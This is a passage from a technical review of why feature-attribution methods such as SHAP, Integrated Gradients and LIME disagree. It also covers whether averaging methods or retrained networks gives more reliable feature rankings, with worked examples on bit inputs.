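They also found that the methods sometimes disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS, especially in rank agreement, and suggested German Credit's larger number of features as a possible reason. Part of the difference may come from the measure, because the rank agreement expected by chance falls from 1/7 on COMPAS to 1/20 on German Credit. In a further experiment with 7 to 128 features, they used rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, whose chance values do not depend on the number of features. Disagreement changed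 little overall, although LIME and KernelSHAP had much lower rank correlations with the other methods on the largest dataset.

On text, with k = 11, rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement between the gradient and gradient times input was higher, at 0.61. LIME had an average rank correlation of 0.273 with the other methods, and KernelSHAP had 0.113.

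For images, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments of each picture and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82. The gradient methods scored single pixels, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Because both the methods and the features changed, this comparison doesn't show which change mattered more.

Sarpong and Commey summarize the study as finding median rank correlations below 0.5. This summary omits most of the variation, since the correlations above range from 0.001 to 0.90. In the original paper, a rank correlation below 0.5 counts as non-trivial disagreement. The threshold for the other five measures is 0.75, barely above the 0.71 expected by chance for feature agreement on the top 5 of 7 features.

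Krishna and colleagues then asked 25 people, 12 of whom had taken part in the interviews, to compare pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was offered and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. They often said they chose a method because it had better theory, was newer, was the usual choice for tabular data, or gave an explanation that matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb to resolve them and five had no clear way to do so.

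### Which agreements follow from the formulas?

On COMPAS, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, across models and values of k. Methods from different pairs, such as the gradient and Integrated Gradients, agreed much less.

For logistic regression, this pattern follows from the formulas. The model computes a raw score w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and converts it into a probability. The slope for each feature is its weight wᵢ times a factor that all the features share. Averaging over noisy copies or along a path changes only the shared factor, so the methods produce these rankings:

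- The gradient and SmoothGrad both rank features by the size of wᵢ.

- Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline both rank them by the size of wᵢ·xᵢ.

- SHAP, applied to the raw score, ranks them by the size of wᵢ times the distance of xᵢ from its average.

All of these scores describe the same weights without error, and they still give three different rankings.

The signs can differ as well. A positive gradient means that raising the feature would raise the output. A positive SHAP value means that the feature's actual value raised the output compared with the average. For bits in a logistic regression, the two signs agree when the bit is 1 and disagree when it is 0, as long as the weight is not 0 and the bit takes both values in the data. If half of the bits are 1, the signs agree for only about half of them, although both methods reflect the same weights.

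### Baselines as the cause

Koenen and Wright argue in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that different baselines cause most of the disagreement. They sort the methods into four groups:

- Plain gradients and SmoothGrad use no baseline.

- Gradient times input and some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, use an implicit baseline of zero.

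- Integrated Gradients and DeepLift use a baseline that the user chooses.

- Expected gradients and DeepSHAP, the Shapley-based methods, use many baselines.

Koenen and Wright tested these methods on simulated data in which each feature has a separate effect on the outcome, so the true effects are known. For each feature, they computed the correlation between its scores and its true effects over 1,000 test samples. They repeated this with 200 trained networks for each setting.

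With the average input as the baseline, the methods in the third group and the Shapley-based methods both had consistently high correlations with the true effects. The two groups performed almost equally well in a first experiment on data scaling and encoding. In a second, with weak, medium and strong effects, the Shapley-based methods did somewhat better on the weak and medium ones. DeepLift's RevealCancel rule and its Shapley version did especially well on binary and categorical features. Gradient times input was close to these methods for linear effects but much worse for nonlinear ones.

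Shifting a feature's scores by a constant or changing their scale does not affect this kind of correlation. In F, switching to another fixed baseline only shifts the scores of x1, so their correlation with its true effect stays exactly 1. But the shift can move x1 from first to last in the ranking of bits for a single sample. Methods can therefore agree on every feature's pattern of effects and still rank the features differently. Koenen and Wright found this on COMPAS, where the methods outside the plain-gradient group had highly correlated scores for each feature but often put different features at the top.

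Plain gradients did badly on this test. For binary features, their correlation with the true effects was strongly negative, which Koenen and Wright attribute to how the networks behave around and between 0 and 1. A low correlation alone would not show that a method is wrong. When a bit's effect doesn't depend on the other bits, its flip effect is the same in every sample, so even a perfect list of flip effects would not correlate with anything.

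Gradient times input also had a negative correlation for binary features with weak effects, which is more worrying. Its score is 0 when the bit is 0, so the slope at 1 must have tended to have the wrong sign. Integrated Gradients recovered the direction of the same effects, and these were trained networks rather than hand-built examples, so the result is direct evidence that the slope at a bit's value can be misleading in practice.

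The third experiment reversed the ranking of the methods. Koenen and Wright simulated 20 features, only 10 of which affected the outcome, and checked whether those 10 had the largest absolute scores in each sample. Plain gradients separated used from unused features almost perfectly for linear and categorical effects, even with little training data. They also did very well for nonlinear effects, but the Shapley-based methods did better when there was plenty of training data. Integrated Gradients and DeepLift with the average input as the baseline did clearly worse than both plain gradients and the Shapley-based methods.

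The reversal makes sense because the two tests measure different things. If an important feature's value is close to its average, a single average baseline gives it a score near zero. The gradient doesn't depend on that distance, so it still shows that the network responds to the feature. A zero baseline causes a similar problem for bits, because it gives every bit that is 0 a score of zero.

These simulations support the claim that baselines cause most of the disagreement, but only for networks whose features are independent and act separately. Koenen and Wright left out correlated features and interactions, the two other main possible causes, so the simulations cannot show that the claim holds in general.

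### Interactions as the cause

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, did the opposite. They kept the background fixed and studied what interactions do. Using the decomposition into single and joint effects described earlier, they compare three ways to score a feature:

- Partial dependence counts only the single effect, which is what the feature adds to the average output when it comes first.

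- SHAP adds an equal share of each joint effect.

- Permutation importance, in their version, adds each joint effect in full. For a single sample, this is the occlusion score with the data as the background.

If there are no joint effects, the three scores are equal. So if they disagree, the model must have interactions. For global importance, Laberge and colleagues average the squared scores, which gives these values for F:

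| Mean squared score | x1 | x2 | x3 and x4, each | x5 and x6, each | x7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.063 | 0 |
| SHAP | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.078 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

The methods agree exactly on x1 and x2, which act separately. They disagree on the XOR bits, which tie with the unused x7 under partial dependence, rank below the AND bits under SHAP, and tie with x2 for second place under permutation importance.

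A similar split appeared in a model of hourly bike rentals. The feature for whether a day is a working day ranked second by permutation importance and fourth by SHAP, but had no importance by partial dependence. The methods disagree because this feature affects what time people ride. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

Laberge and colleagues reduce such disagreements by dividing the data into regions with a decision tree called a functional-decomposition tree (FD-tree). At each step, the tree makes the split that leaves the weakest interactions within the two parts. They compute the scores separately in each region, using only that region's samples as the background. For the bike data, every tree first separated working days from other days.

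The experiments covered 540 trees on 60 models, which were random forests or boosted trees from six datasets. Scores tend to be smaller in a smaller region, which reduces the distance between methods even if their relative disagreement is unchanged. The FD-trees were therefore compared with random trees and with ordinary regression trees, which make the scores as small as possible. The ordinary trees produced the smallest scores, but the FD-trees reduced disagreement more. This is good evidence that interactions, and not just the size of the scores, caused much of the disagreement.

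F needs only two splits, on x4 and x5, to remove all its interactions. In the region where x4 is 0, the XOR is just x3, and all three methods give x3 a score of 0.25. But x4 is constant within each region, so it scores 0 in all of them. The same is true of every bit used for a split. Only the structure of the tree shows that these bits matter, so one has to report it along with the regional rankings.

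Some functions of bits need far too many regions. The XOR of m bits, for example, needs 2ᵐ⁻¹, because it still has a joint effect until m − 1 of the bits are fixed. The search for regions can also fail at the first split. One of the objectives that Laberge and colleagues use measures the total variance of the joint effects. For the XOR of three bits, it is 0.25 in each region whether the tree splits on one of the three bits or on an unused bit, so it can't distinguish a useful split from a useless one. Another of their objectives, the distance between partial dependence and permutation importance, can distinguish them because it adds up the joint effects separately for each feature. It is 0.5 in each region after a useful split and 0.75 after a useless one. In their experiments, whenever the objectives differed significantly, this one left the least disagreement.

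### Absent features as the cause

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, add a second cause, which is how a method fills in absent features. Their example is the function

3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4

where X2 and X3 are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, X1 varies around 0, and X4 varies around X3.

Partial dependence gives X1 a score of 0 because its effect is positive half the time and negative the other half. A method that counts joint effects in full gives it 3·X1·X2. Splitting the data on X2 makes the effect 3·X1 in one region and −3·X1 in the other, and the methods then agree. Scores for X4 differ for another reason. Marginal filling gives X4 only its own term, 2·X4, apart from a constant, while conditional filling also includes what X4's value indicates about X3. Splitting on X3 removes this difference because X4 then provides no further information about X3.

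GRANITE looks for regions that reduce either kind of disagreement. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on the bike data, learning the regions from training data and measuring disagreement on test data. For a neural network, this much of the original disagreement remained:

| Source of disagreement | One level of splits | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions, local scores | 26% | 10% | 3% |
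| Interactions, global importance | 36% | 12% | 3% |
| Filling, local scores | 37% | 15% | 11% |
| Filling, global importance | 21% | 9% | 2% |

Boosted trees and random forests gave similar results. The percentages include any reduction that comes from scores being smaller in smaller regions. The regions for each row were chosen for that row's kind of disagreement, so three levels of splits do not necessarily remove both kinds at once. Herbinger and colleagues note that the approach works best when effects change abruptly, because smooth changes can require many regions.

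The methods can agree within regions without showing which bit the network uses. In the first section's example of two identical bits, marginal filling gives all the credit to a, while conditional filling gives half of it to b. Splitting on b makes both bits constant in each region, so both methods give a and b scores of 0.

Herbinger and colleagues attribute all disagreement to how methods handle interactions and how they fill in absent features. This is partly a matter of definition, because they count two methods as disagreeing only if they differ in one of those two choices. Their framework can include the effect that Koenen and Wright studied, because it allows filling with a fixed baseline. It does not cover the plain gradient, which doesn't fill in absent features.

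### Do the methods answer the same question?

Sarpong and Commey argue that much of the reported disagreement compares different quantities, so nobody should expect the methods to agree. They hold that a disagreement says something about the model only if both methods share a baseline, a way of filling in absent features, a path and a distribution of perturbations. Before reporting a disagreement, they recommend these checks:

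1. Do both methods explain the same output, with the same features?

2. Do they use the same baseline and fill in absent features in the same way?

3. How large is each method's approximation error, compared with a run that uses more samples or steps?

Only if the first two match, and approximation error can't account for the difference, do they count it as a real disagreement.

The logistic regression example supports them, since its three rankings differ and none is wrong. The checks are easy to run and would have revealed several of the differences described above. But the principle is too strict if it means that other disagreements carry no information about the model. Partial dependence and SHAP measure different quantities, and the gap between them still reveals interactions. For F, the gap identifies exactly the four bits that interact. For this reason, Laberge and colleagues recommend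 showing partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance side by side.

The same goes for a gap between exact Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values on bits. The comparison fails the strict test because the two methods follow different paths, but the gap shows that the network's output at inputs between 0 and 1 is affecting the scores.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a result about methods with two properties. The result doesn't explain why the methods disagree, though it may sound as if it does. The first property is completeness. The second is that if the function is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

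Suppose someone uses the scores for one sample to decide between two claims about the model near that sample, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with this feature". By the theorem, the worst-case chance of a correct answer when the first claim is true, plus the worst-case chance when the second is true, is at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

One feature is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the sample be 1, and compare two functions:

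- f(t) = t

- g(t) = 4t up to t = 1/2, and 3 − 2t after that

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the sample, so by completeness both must score 1, even though at t = 1 the first is rising and the second is falling. The score depends only on the function's values at the two endpoints.

The theorem assumes that the feature is continuous and that some of the baseline's values lie outside the neighborhood in question. It also assumes that the model comes from a class rich enough to include functions like g, a condition that reasonably large ReLU networks meet. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete features only if those features have more than a few values.

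So the theorem does not directly apply to bits. A single bit has no values between the baseline and the sample at which the function could switch between rising and falling. For a function of one bit, if the baseline is 0 and the bit is 1, the bit's score is its flip effect.

With two or more bits, however, interactions create a similar problem. At (1,1), with zeros as the baseline, the Shapley value of a is the average of its flip effect and what it adds when it comes first. The latter depends on the outputs at (0,0) and (1,0), which can have any value, so the same score is compatible with any flip effect. Even the scores of both bits together don't determine the flip effects, since AND and OR get identical scores at (1,1), although flipping either bit there changes the output of AND but not of OR.

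Several things remain possible despite the theorem:

- Methods without completeness can succeed. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient reliably detects whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature. This doesn't help with bits, which have no small changes.

- Scores may be informative for the networks that training actually produces. The theorem covers the worst case over all models in the class.

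- Scores from many samples can contain information that one sample lacks. The theorem of Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows this, since a SHAP value of 0 on every possible bit string does prove that the network ignores the bit.

Bilodeau and colleagues addressed the second possibility by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted how the output would change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images no method did much better than guessing. The tests left out categorical features, so they provide little evidence about flipping a bit.

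*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It argues that failure on these functions is more surprising than failure on complex ones, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't imply that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey read it that way. For a sum of separate functions, the two required properties fix every score once the baseline is given, so all the methods that the theorem covers must agree. The proof relies on models for which every such method gives the same score, whatever the model does near the sample. Agreement between SHAP and Integrated Gradients is therefore weak evidence that either one describes how the output responds to a change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend measuring the response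 directly by running the model many times. For one bit in one sample, a single flip is enough.

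## Does averaging over methods or retrained networks give a better ranking?

When attribution methods disagree about which bits matter, one option is to average their scores for the same network, in the hope that the errors cancel. Another is to train the network several times and average one method's scores over the copies, though the result then describes the group of networks rather than a single one.

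### What an average over methods guarantees

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, support averaging with a short proof. Suppose a bit has a true score t in one sample, and J methods give it the scores s₁, …, s_J, with mean s̄. The squared error of method j is

(sⱼ − t)² = (sⱼ − s̄)² + 2·(sⱼ − s̄)·(s̄ − t) + (s̄ − t)²

Averaging over the methods removes the middle term, because the differences sⱼ − s̄ add up to 0. Rearranging the rest gives

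(s̄ − t)² = (1/J)·Σ (sⱼ − t)² − (1/J)·Σ (sⱼ − s̄)²

The squared error of the average equals the methods' mean squared error minus the spread between them. The same holds when the terms are summed over all features and samples. Because the spread is never negative, the average's squared error is never larger than the methods' mean squared error, and it is smaller unless all the methods agree.

However, the average can still be worse than the best method. Suppose the true score is 0 and two methods give 1 and 3. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, with a mean of 5, and the spread is 1. The average score is 2, and its squared error of 4 is better than the mean of 5 but worse than the first method's 1. An average of two methods beats both of them only if their errors have opposite signs and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. For example, if the scores are 1 and −2, the average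 is −0.5 and its squared error is 0.25.

Averaging does not cancel errors that all the methods share. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and Shapley values all miss the XOR bits at (1,1), so their average misses them too.

The proof holds for any value of t, even one far from all the methods' scores. If the true score in the first example were −10, the average would have an error of 144 and the typical method an error of 145. The gain from averaging is still 1, because it equals the spread of the scores, so it doesn't show that the average is close to the truth. There may not even be a single true score that all the methods estimate. For example, the average of a flip effect and a Shapley value is neither the effect of a flip nor a share of the output.

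A smaller squared error does not guarantee a better ranking either, as this example with two bits shows:

| | Bit A | Bit B | Squared error | Top bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 2 | 1 | | A |
| Methods 1 and 2, each | 2.1 | 2 | 1.01 | A |
| Method 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | B |
| Average of the three | 1.4 | 1.67 | 0.80 | B |

The average has a smaller error than any of the three methods, but it ranks the wrong bit first, while two of the methods rank the bits in the correct order.

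### Putting the scores on one scale

Methods also produce scores of very different sizes, and a plain average then follows the method with the largest numbers. Suppose three methods score the features A, B and C as (100, 50, 0), (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.8). Two of the three put C first, but the plain average puts it last:

| Way of combining | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 33.4 | 16.8 | 0.57 | A, B, C |
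| Average after dividing each method's scores by their sum | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.46 | C, A, B |
| Average after converting to a normal distribution | −0.32 | 0 | 0.32 | C, B, A |
| Mean rank, where 1 is the top | 2.33 | 2 | 1.67 | C, B, A |

Rieger and Hansen divide each method's scores by their sum. This removes the difference in scale between methods but keeps the proportions within each one, so A still ranks above B because of its much higher score under the first method.

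The conversion to a normal distribution comes from *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024). It replaces each method's scores with values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, keeping the features in the same order. In the table, each method's top feature gets 0.97, the middle one 0 and the last one −0.97.

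Like the mean rank, this conversion discards the gaps between scores. If a network uses only 3 of 64 bits, a method may give tiny, mostly noisy scores to the other 61, but their ranks still spread from 4 to 64. One method's mistake can also push a bit well down the combined ranking. A bit that two methods rank first and a third ranks 40th has a mean rank of 14, which puts it behind a bit that all three rank 13th.

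Rieger and Hansen tested their average on five image classifiers. They divided each picture into segments, replaced the segments with the highest scores first, and measured how quickly the output fell. The average combined five methods: saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation (a gradient that blocks negative signals on the way back) and Grad-CAM (which uses a late layer of an image network to make a coarse map). Higher scores are better:

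| Network | Best single method | Its score | Average of methods | Average with a penalty for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Grad-CAM | 78.7 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| ResNet101 | Grad-CAM | 77.8 | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet50 | Guided backpropagation | 80.9 | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | SmoothGrad | 75.0 | 76.7 | 76.7 |

The average matched or beat the best single method every time, which is more than the proof guarantees. The best single method changed from network to network, so averaging was a safe choice for someone who didn't know which method to use.

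On small pictures of handwritten digits, the average was only about as good as the best single method. These pictures are nearly black and white, so they are closer to bits than photographs. Rieger and Hansen suggest that the methods have less uncertainty to average away on simple tasks. They also warn that their test is less reliable on these pictures because black pixels carry information too.

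They also found that an average of methods is harder to manipulate. Attackers made invisible changes to a picture so that its explanation would resemble another picture's. The attacks raised the correlation with the target explanation by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods, but by 0.54 for an average of three. The result may not apply to bits, which can't be changed by an amount too small to see.

Tětková and colleagues got a less favorable result. They compared 13 methods and their average on two networks that detect damage in barley grains, combining 24 measures of quality into one overall ranking for each network. The average came 9th of 14 for one kind of damage and 7th for the other. They suspect that missing results, which they filled in with medians, lowered its rank. Even so, for the first kind of damage, a randomly chosen method would have outranked the average more often than not.

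### Penalizing disagreement

Some schemes lower a feature's score when the methods disagree about it. The last column of the table above shows Rieger and Hansen's version, which divides the average by the standard deviation between methods plus a constant equal to ten times the mean standard deviation. A feature with average disagreement therefore scores only about 9% lower than one with the same average score and no disagreement, which helps explain why the two versions of the average performed so similarly.

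Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, work with ranks instead. Their concern is that plain averages can hide a feature. If three methods score it v, v and −2v, its average is 0, although every method considers it important. Their scheme has three steps:

1. Rank the features by absolute score under each method.

2. Take a weighted average of each feature's ranks. Scores near 0 get larger weights, which pulls the feature down the list.

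3. Raise the average rank by 15% for each method that disagrees about the sign.

The penalty grows toward the bottom of the list, since 15% moves a feature from position 2 to 2.3 but from 40 to 46. A score of exactly 0 makes the weight infinite. With a baseline of zeros, every bit that equals 0 gets this score, so the formula needs a small added constant to handle raw bits.

Vascotto and colleagues tested the scheme on eight tabular datasets, combining DeepLift, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. For each dataset they trained three networks of different sizes, then tested whether a stable explanation, meaning one that changes little between similar inputs, is a sign that the networks will agree on the class. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the scheme did better than a plain average on four datasets and worse on three. Results ranged from 0.67 for the scheme against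 0.39 for the average on bank marketing data to 0.48 against 0.59 on wine data. No comparison was possible on the eighth dataset because the networks always agreed. The experiment tests whether unstable explanations warn of doubtful predictions, not whether the top-ranked features are the right ones.

Disagreement can be a sign of an interaction, as in the example function F, so there is also a reason not to penalize it when ranking bits. A penalty would push F's XOR bits further down the ranking.

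### Choosing the weights

*Towards Aggregating Weighted Feature Attributions* (Bhatt, Ravikumar and Moura, 2019) takes a weighted average of one method's scores over several samples. To explain a prediction, its algorithm AVA (Aggregate Valuation of Antecedents) finds the ten training samples with the most influence on that prediction. A sample's influence is how much the error on the prediction would change if the sample counted slightly more in training. AVA then averages the scores of those ten samples, weighted by influence.

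AVA was tested by training a small decision tree on the same data and counting how many of the tree's features the explanation recovered. Across two neural networks and five datasets, AVA recovered more of these features than SHAP or Integrated Gradients alone in 19 of 20 comparisons. On Titanic passenger data, for instance, it raised the share recovered by Integrated Gradients from 63% to 88% for one network. In the one exception, also on the Titanic data, the share recovered by SHAP fell from 78% to 75%.

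The decision tree is a separate model, though, and the network may rely on other features. The tree also gives the same list of features for every sample. Averaging over ten samples makes a local explanation more like a global one, and this alone could bring it closer to the tree's list.

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, take a weighted average of the methods' scores. For each sample, they look for nonnegative weights that add up to 1 and minimize a chosen measure of error. Suppose the true score is 0. If two methods give 1 and −2, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 produce exactly 0. If they give 1 and 3, it is best to put all the weight on the first, which still leaves an error of 1. The weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest scores, so no weights can remove an error that all the methods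 share. Decker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend combining a diverse set of methods.

In practice nobody knows the true scores, so they use two measures that do not need them:

- Infidelity: change random parts of the input, use the scores to predict how the output will change, and average the squared error of the predictions.

- Average sensitivity: change the input slightly and measure how much the scores change.

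With squared distances, both are quadratic in the weights and so are easy to minimize. The error decomposition also applies to infidelity, so the infidelity of the weighted average equals the weighted average of the methods' infidelities minus a term for the spread of their predictions.

Decker and colleagues chose the weights using 50 random changes per image and tested them on 200 new ones. The table shows infidelity for combinations of seven methods, where lower is better:

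| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Weights that minimize infidelity | Weights that minimize sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 | 2.678 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 | 2.956 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 | 0.483 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 | 0.407 |
| SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 | 0.366 |

The plain average did worse than the best single method on all five networks, though only narrowly on two. In a similar experiment on sensitivity, it did worse on four out of five. The optimized weights did better than both the plain average and the best single method on the measure they were meant to improve.

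The weights for most methods varied from almost 0 to almost 1, depending on the image. This is a drawback for a global ranking, because averaging over samples mixes two different quantities if one sample's scores come mostly from plain gradients and another's from Integrated Gradients.

### Is the measure a fair judge?

The usefulness of optimized weights depends on the measure they optimize, and improving one measure can worsen another. Compared with the plain average, weights that minimized sensitivity gave higher infidelity on three of the five networks in the table, and weights that minimized infidelity gave higher sensitivity on four. A third test removed the pixels ranked most important and measured the drop in the network's confidence. The weights chosen for sensitivity did best on this test, and guided backpropagation alone did better than the weights chosen for infidelity.

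If the inputs are bits and every random change flips a single bit, infidelity is the mean squared difference between the scores and the flip effects. The best possible scores by this measure are the flip effects themselves, and we can measure those directly instead of approximating them with a weighted average of other methods.

If the changes flip several bits at once, different scores do best on the measure. For XOR at (1,1), scores of −1 and −1 match the effects of flipping each bit alone. Flipping both bits leaves the output unchanged, so matching that change requires scores that add up to 0. The best compromise depends on how often each kind of change occurs, which the person running the test decides.

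Sensitivity is a worse guide when the inputs are bits. An explanation that gives every bit the same score in every sample has the best possible sensitivity, 0, but contains no information. The smallest possible change to a bit string is one flip, and in XOR, flipping one bit reverses the effect of flipping the other. Correct scores therefore have to change a lot, which makes their sensitivity worse.

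Something similar may have happened with images. Guided backpropagation had the lowest sensitivity of any single method on three of the four networks where Decker and colleagues could use it. But Adebayo and colleagues had found that this method acts like an edge detector and does not depend on what the network has learned (cited in Elangovan and Ting, 2026, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*). A stable map of edges would have low sensitivity whatever the network relies on.

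### Equally accurate models can rank features differently

All these schemes explain one trained network. The same method may rank the features differently for another network that was trained for the same task and is just as accurate.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP feature rankings of four tree-based models and logistic regression on 24 datasets. The models' average accuracies ranged from 79% to 83%. It used only samples for which all five models predicted the same class, about 68% of the total. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rankings of two models had a rank correlation below 0.5.

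A further experiment included neural networks:

| Models compared | Mean rank correlation | Share of comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.51 | 48.8% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model determines the explanation. A theorem in the paper supports this for linear and tree-based models when the data contain interactions, which linear models cannot represent. The evidence is weaker for neural networks, because two neural networks disagreed almost as often as a linear and a tree-based model did. Thackshanaramana attributes the networks' disagreement to their random starting weights and the order of the training samples.

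The models agreed on the predicted class but may still be different functions. Suppose two networks with input bits a and b have the raw scores 3a + b − 0.5 and a + 3b − 0.5, and both predict "yes" when the score is positive. They predict the same class for every input, but the first relies mainly on a and the second mainly on b, so their rankings differ and each is correct for its own network.

Caraker and colleagues found that retraining with a new random seed often reverses the order of correlated features. But when Thackshanaramana retrained XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, with a new seed on the same data, the rankings agreed perfectly. This is probably because Thackshanaramana used the default settings, under which XGBoost samples nothing at random, so changing the seed would have produced an identical model.

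The study also checks explanations for single samples by averaging the rank correlations between the explanations of several models that predict the same class. When this average was above 0.7, a further model agreed with the explanation 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5.

### Why no ranking suits every copy

Caraker and colleagues prove that some of this variation is unavoidable. They consider three properties of a ranking:

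- It is faithful if it puts the features in the order of their scores in the network it explains.

- It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained copy.

- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair of features. This is unrelated to the completeness of attribution scores.

Suppose two features, j and k, are so strongly correlated that j scores above k in one copy of the network and below k in another. A complete ranking must put one first, say j. A stable ranking then puts j first for both copies, which is wrong for the second. So no ranking can be complete, stable and correct for every copy.

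The proof assumes that such a pair of copies exists. Caraker and colleagues argue that this is inevitable when two features are interchangeable in the data and training involves randomness. In boosted trees, the feature that happens to be chosen first accounts for most of the shared signal. In neural networks, the random starting weights can have a similar effect.

They solve this by giving up completeness. DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) trains multiple copies (e.g. 25), computes each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in every copy, and averages these values across copies. It then compares two features by dividing the mean difference between their scores by its standard error. If the result is between −1.96 and 1.96, DASH treats them as tied.

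The experiments measured how often two independent runs put a pair of features in opposite orders. The data were simulated, with groups of five correlated features:

| Method | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 16.0% | 16.4% | 18.7% |
| Single model, with resampled data for SHAP | 16.2% | 16.1% | 18.8% |
| Average over 25 models | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.7% |

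Resampling the data for SHAP doesn't help, because it only reduces the error in explaining one model. A summary in the paper gives a rate below 1% with 25 models, but this experiment does not support that figure. Ranking two features only if their confidence intervals did not overlap gave rates of 0.2% to 3.1%, but it left almost half of the pairs unranked.

Averaging alone can't settle the order of two interchangeable features. Their average scores move closer together as the number of copies grows, but in any finite group one is slightly ahead by chance, and another group is just as likely to reverse the order. The ranking therefore needs the rule for declaring ties. The improvement in the table must come from pairs whose average scores really differ, which a single model often ranks in the wrong order.

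The number of copies needed depends on the pair. Let Δ be the mean difference between two features' scores over all possible copies, and σ the standard deviation of that difference. To keep the chance of the wrong order at or below 5%, the number of copies must be at least

2.71 · (σ/Δ)²

If σ is twice Δ, 11 copies are enough, but if σ is ten times Δ, it takes 271. For the least stable pair in a breast cancer dataset, the formula gives about 120 copies. With 25 models, that pair changed order in 29.8% of comparisons. Caraker and colleagues report that this fell to 0% with 50 models, which is surprisingly low, since the formula implies a 14% chance of the wrong order with 50.

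To save computation, they suggest starting with 5 copies and adding more only if some pairs remain unclear. They estimate this would take about 12 copies per dataset on average. If some training runs may have failed, the median is safer than the mean, but it needs about 57% more copies for the same precision.

### Stability depends on the method too

These figures are for SHAP, and another attribution method could make the same networks look more or less stable. Elangovan and Ting demonstrate this with three networks that classify chest X-rays. They compared each network's explanations at two stages of training, using images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. The table shows how far the highlighted areas overlapped, where 1 means complete overlap:

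| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks most stable with LayerCAM and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++, while ResNet50V2 looks least stable with both, even though both methods are related to Grad-CAM. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability depends on both the network and the method, so anyone who calls a network stable should name the method or test several. They also prefer choosing a network that is stable under several methods before deployment to averaging conflicting explanations afterwards.

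The experiment followed one training process and did not compare retrained copies. Some of the change may be real, because the networks were still learning between the two stages. But that learning can't explain why the order of two networks depends on the method, since both methods were applied to the same networks at the same stages.

### The group and the network in use

An average over retrained copies describes what networks of this kind tend to learn. Caraker and colleagues call this a population-level explanation, as opposed to a model-level explanation of one network. The difference matters most for redundant bits. Suppose a and b are always equal in the data, and half of the copies compute f = a while the other half compute f = b. With marginal filling and fair bits, each bit's mean absolute SHAP value, averaged over the copies, is 0.25. In a copy that computes f = a, however, the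 scores are 0.5 for a and 0 for b, and flipping b does not change the output.

The average would also be 0.25 for both bits if every copy computed (a + b)/2. The variation between copies distinguishes these cases. The standard deviation of each bit's score is 0.25 if each copy uses only one bit, and 0 if every copy uses both.

For a cryptographer who wants to know which ciphertext bits carry a signal, the average over copies may be more useful. It can show that both a and b are informative, while a single network might show only one of them. The average still misses any bit that no copy learned to use.

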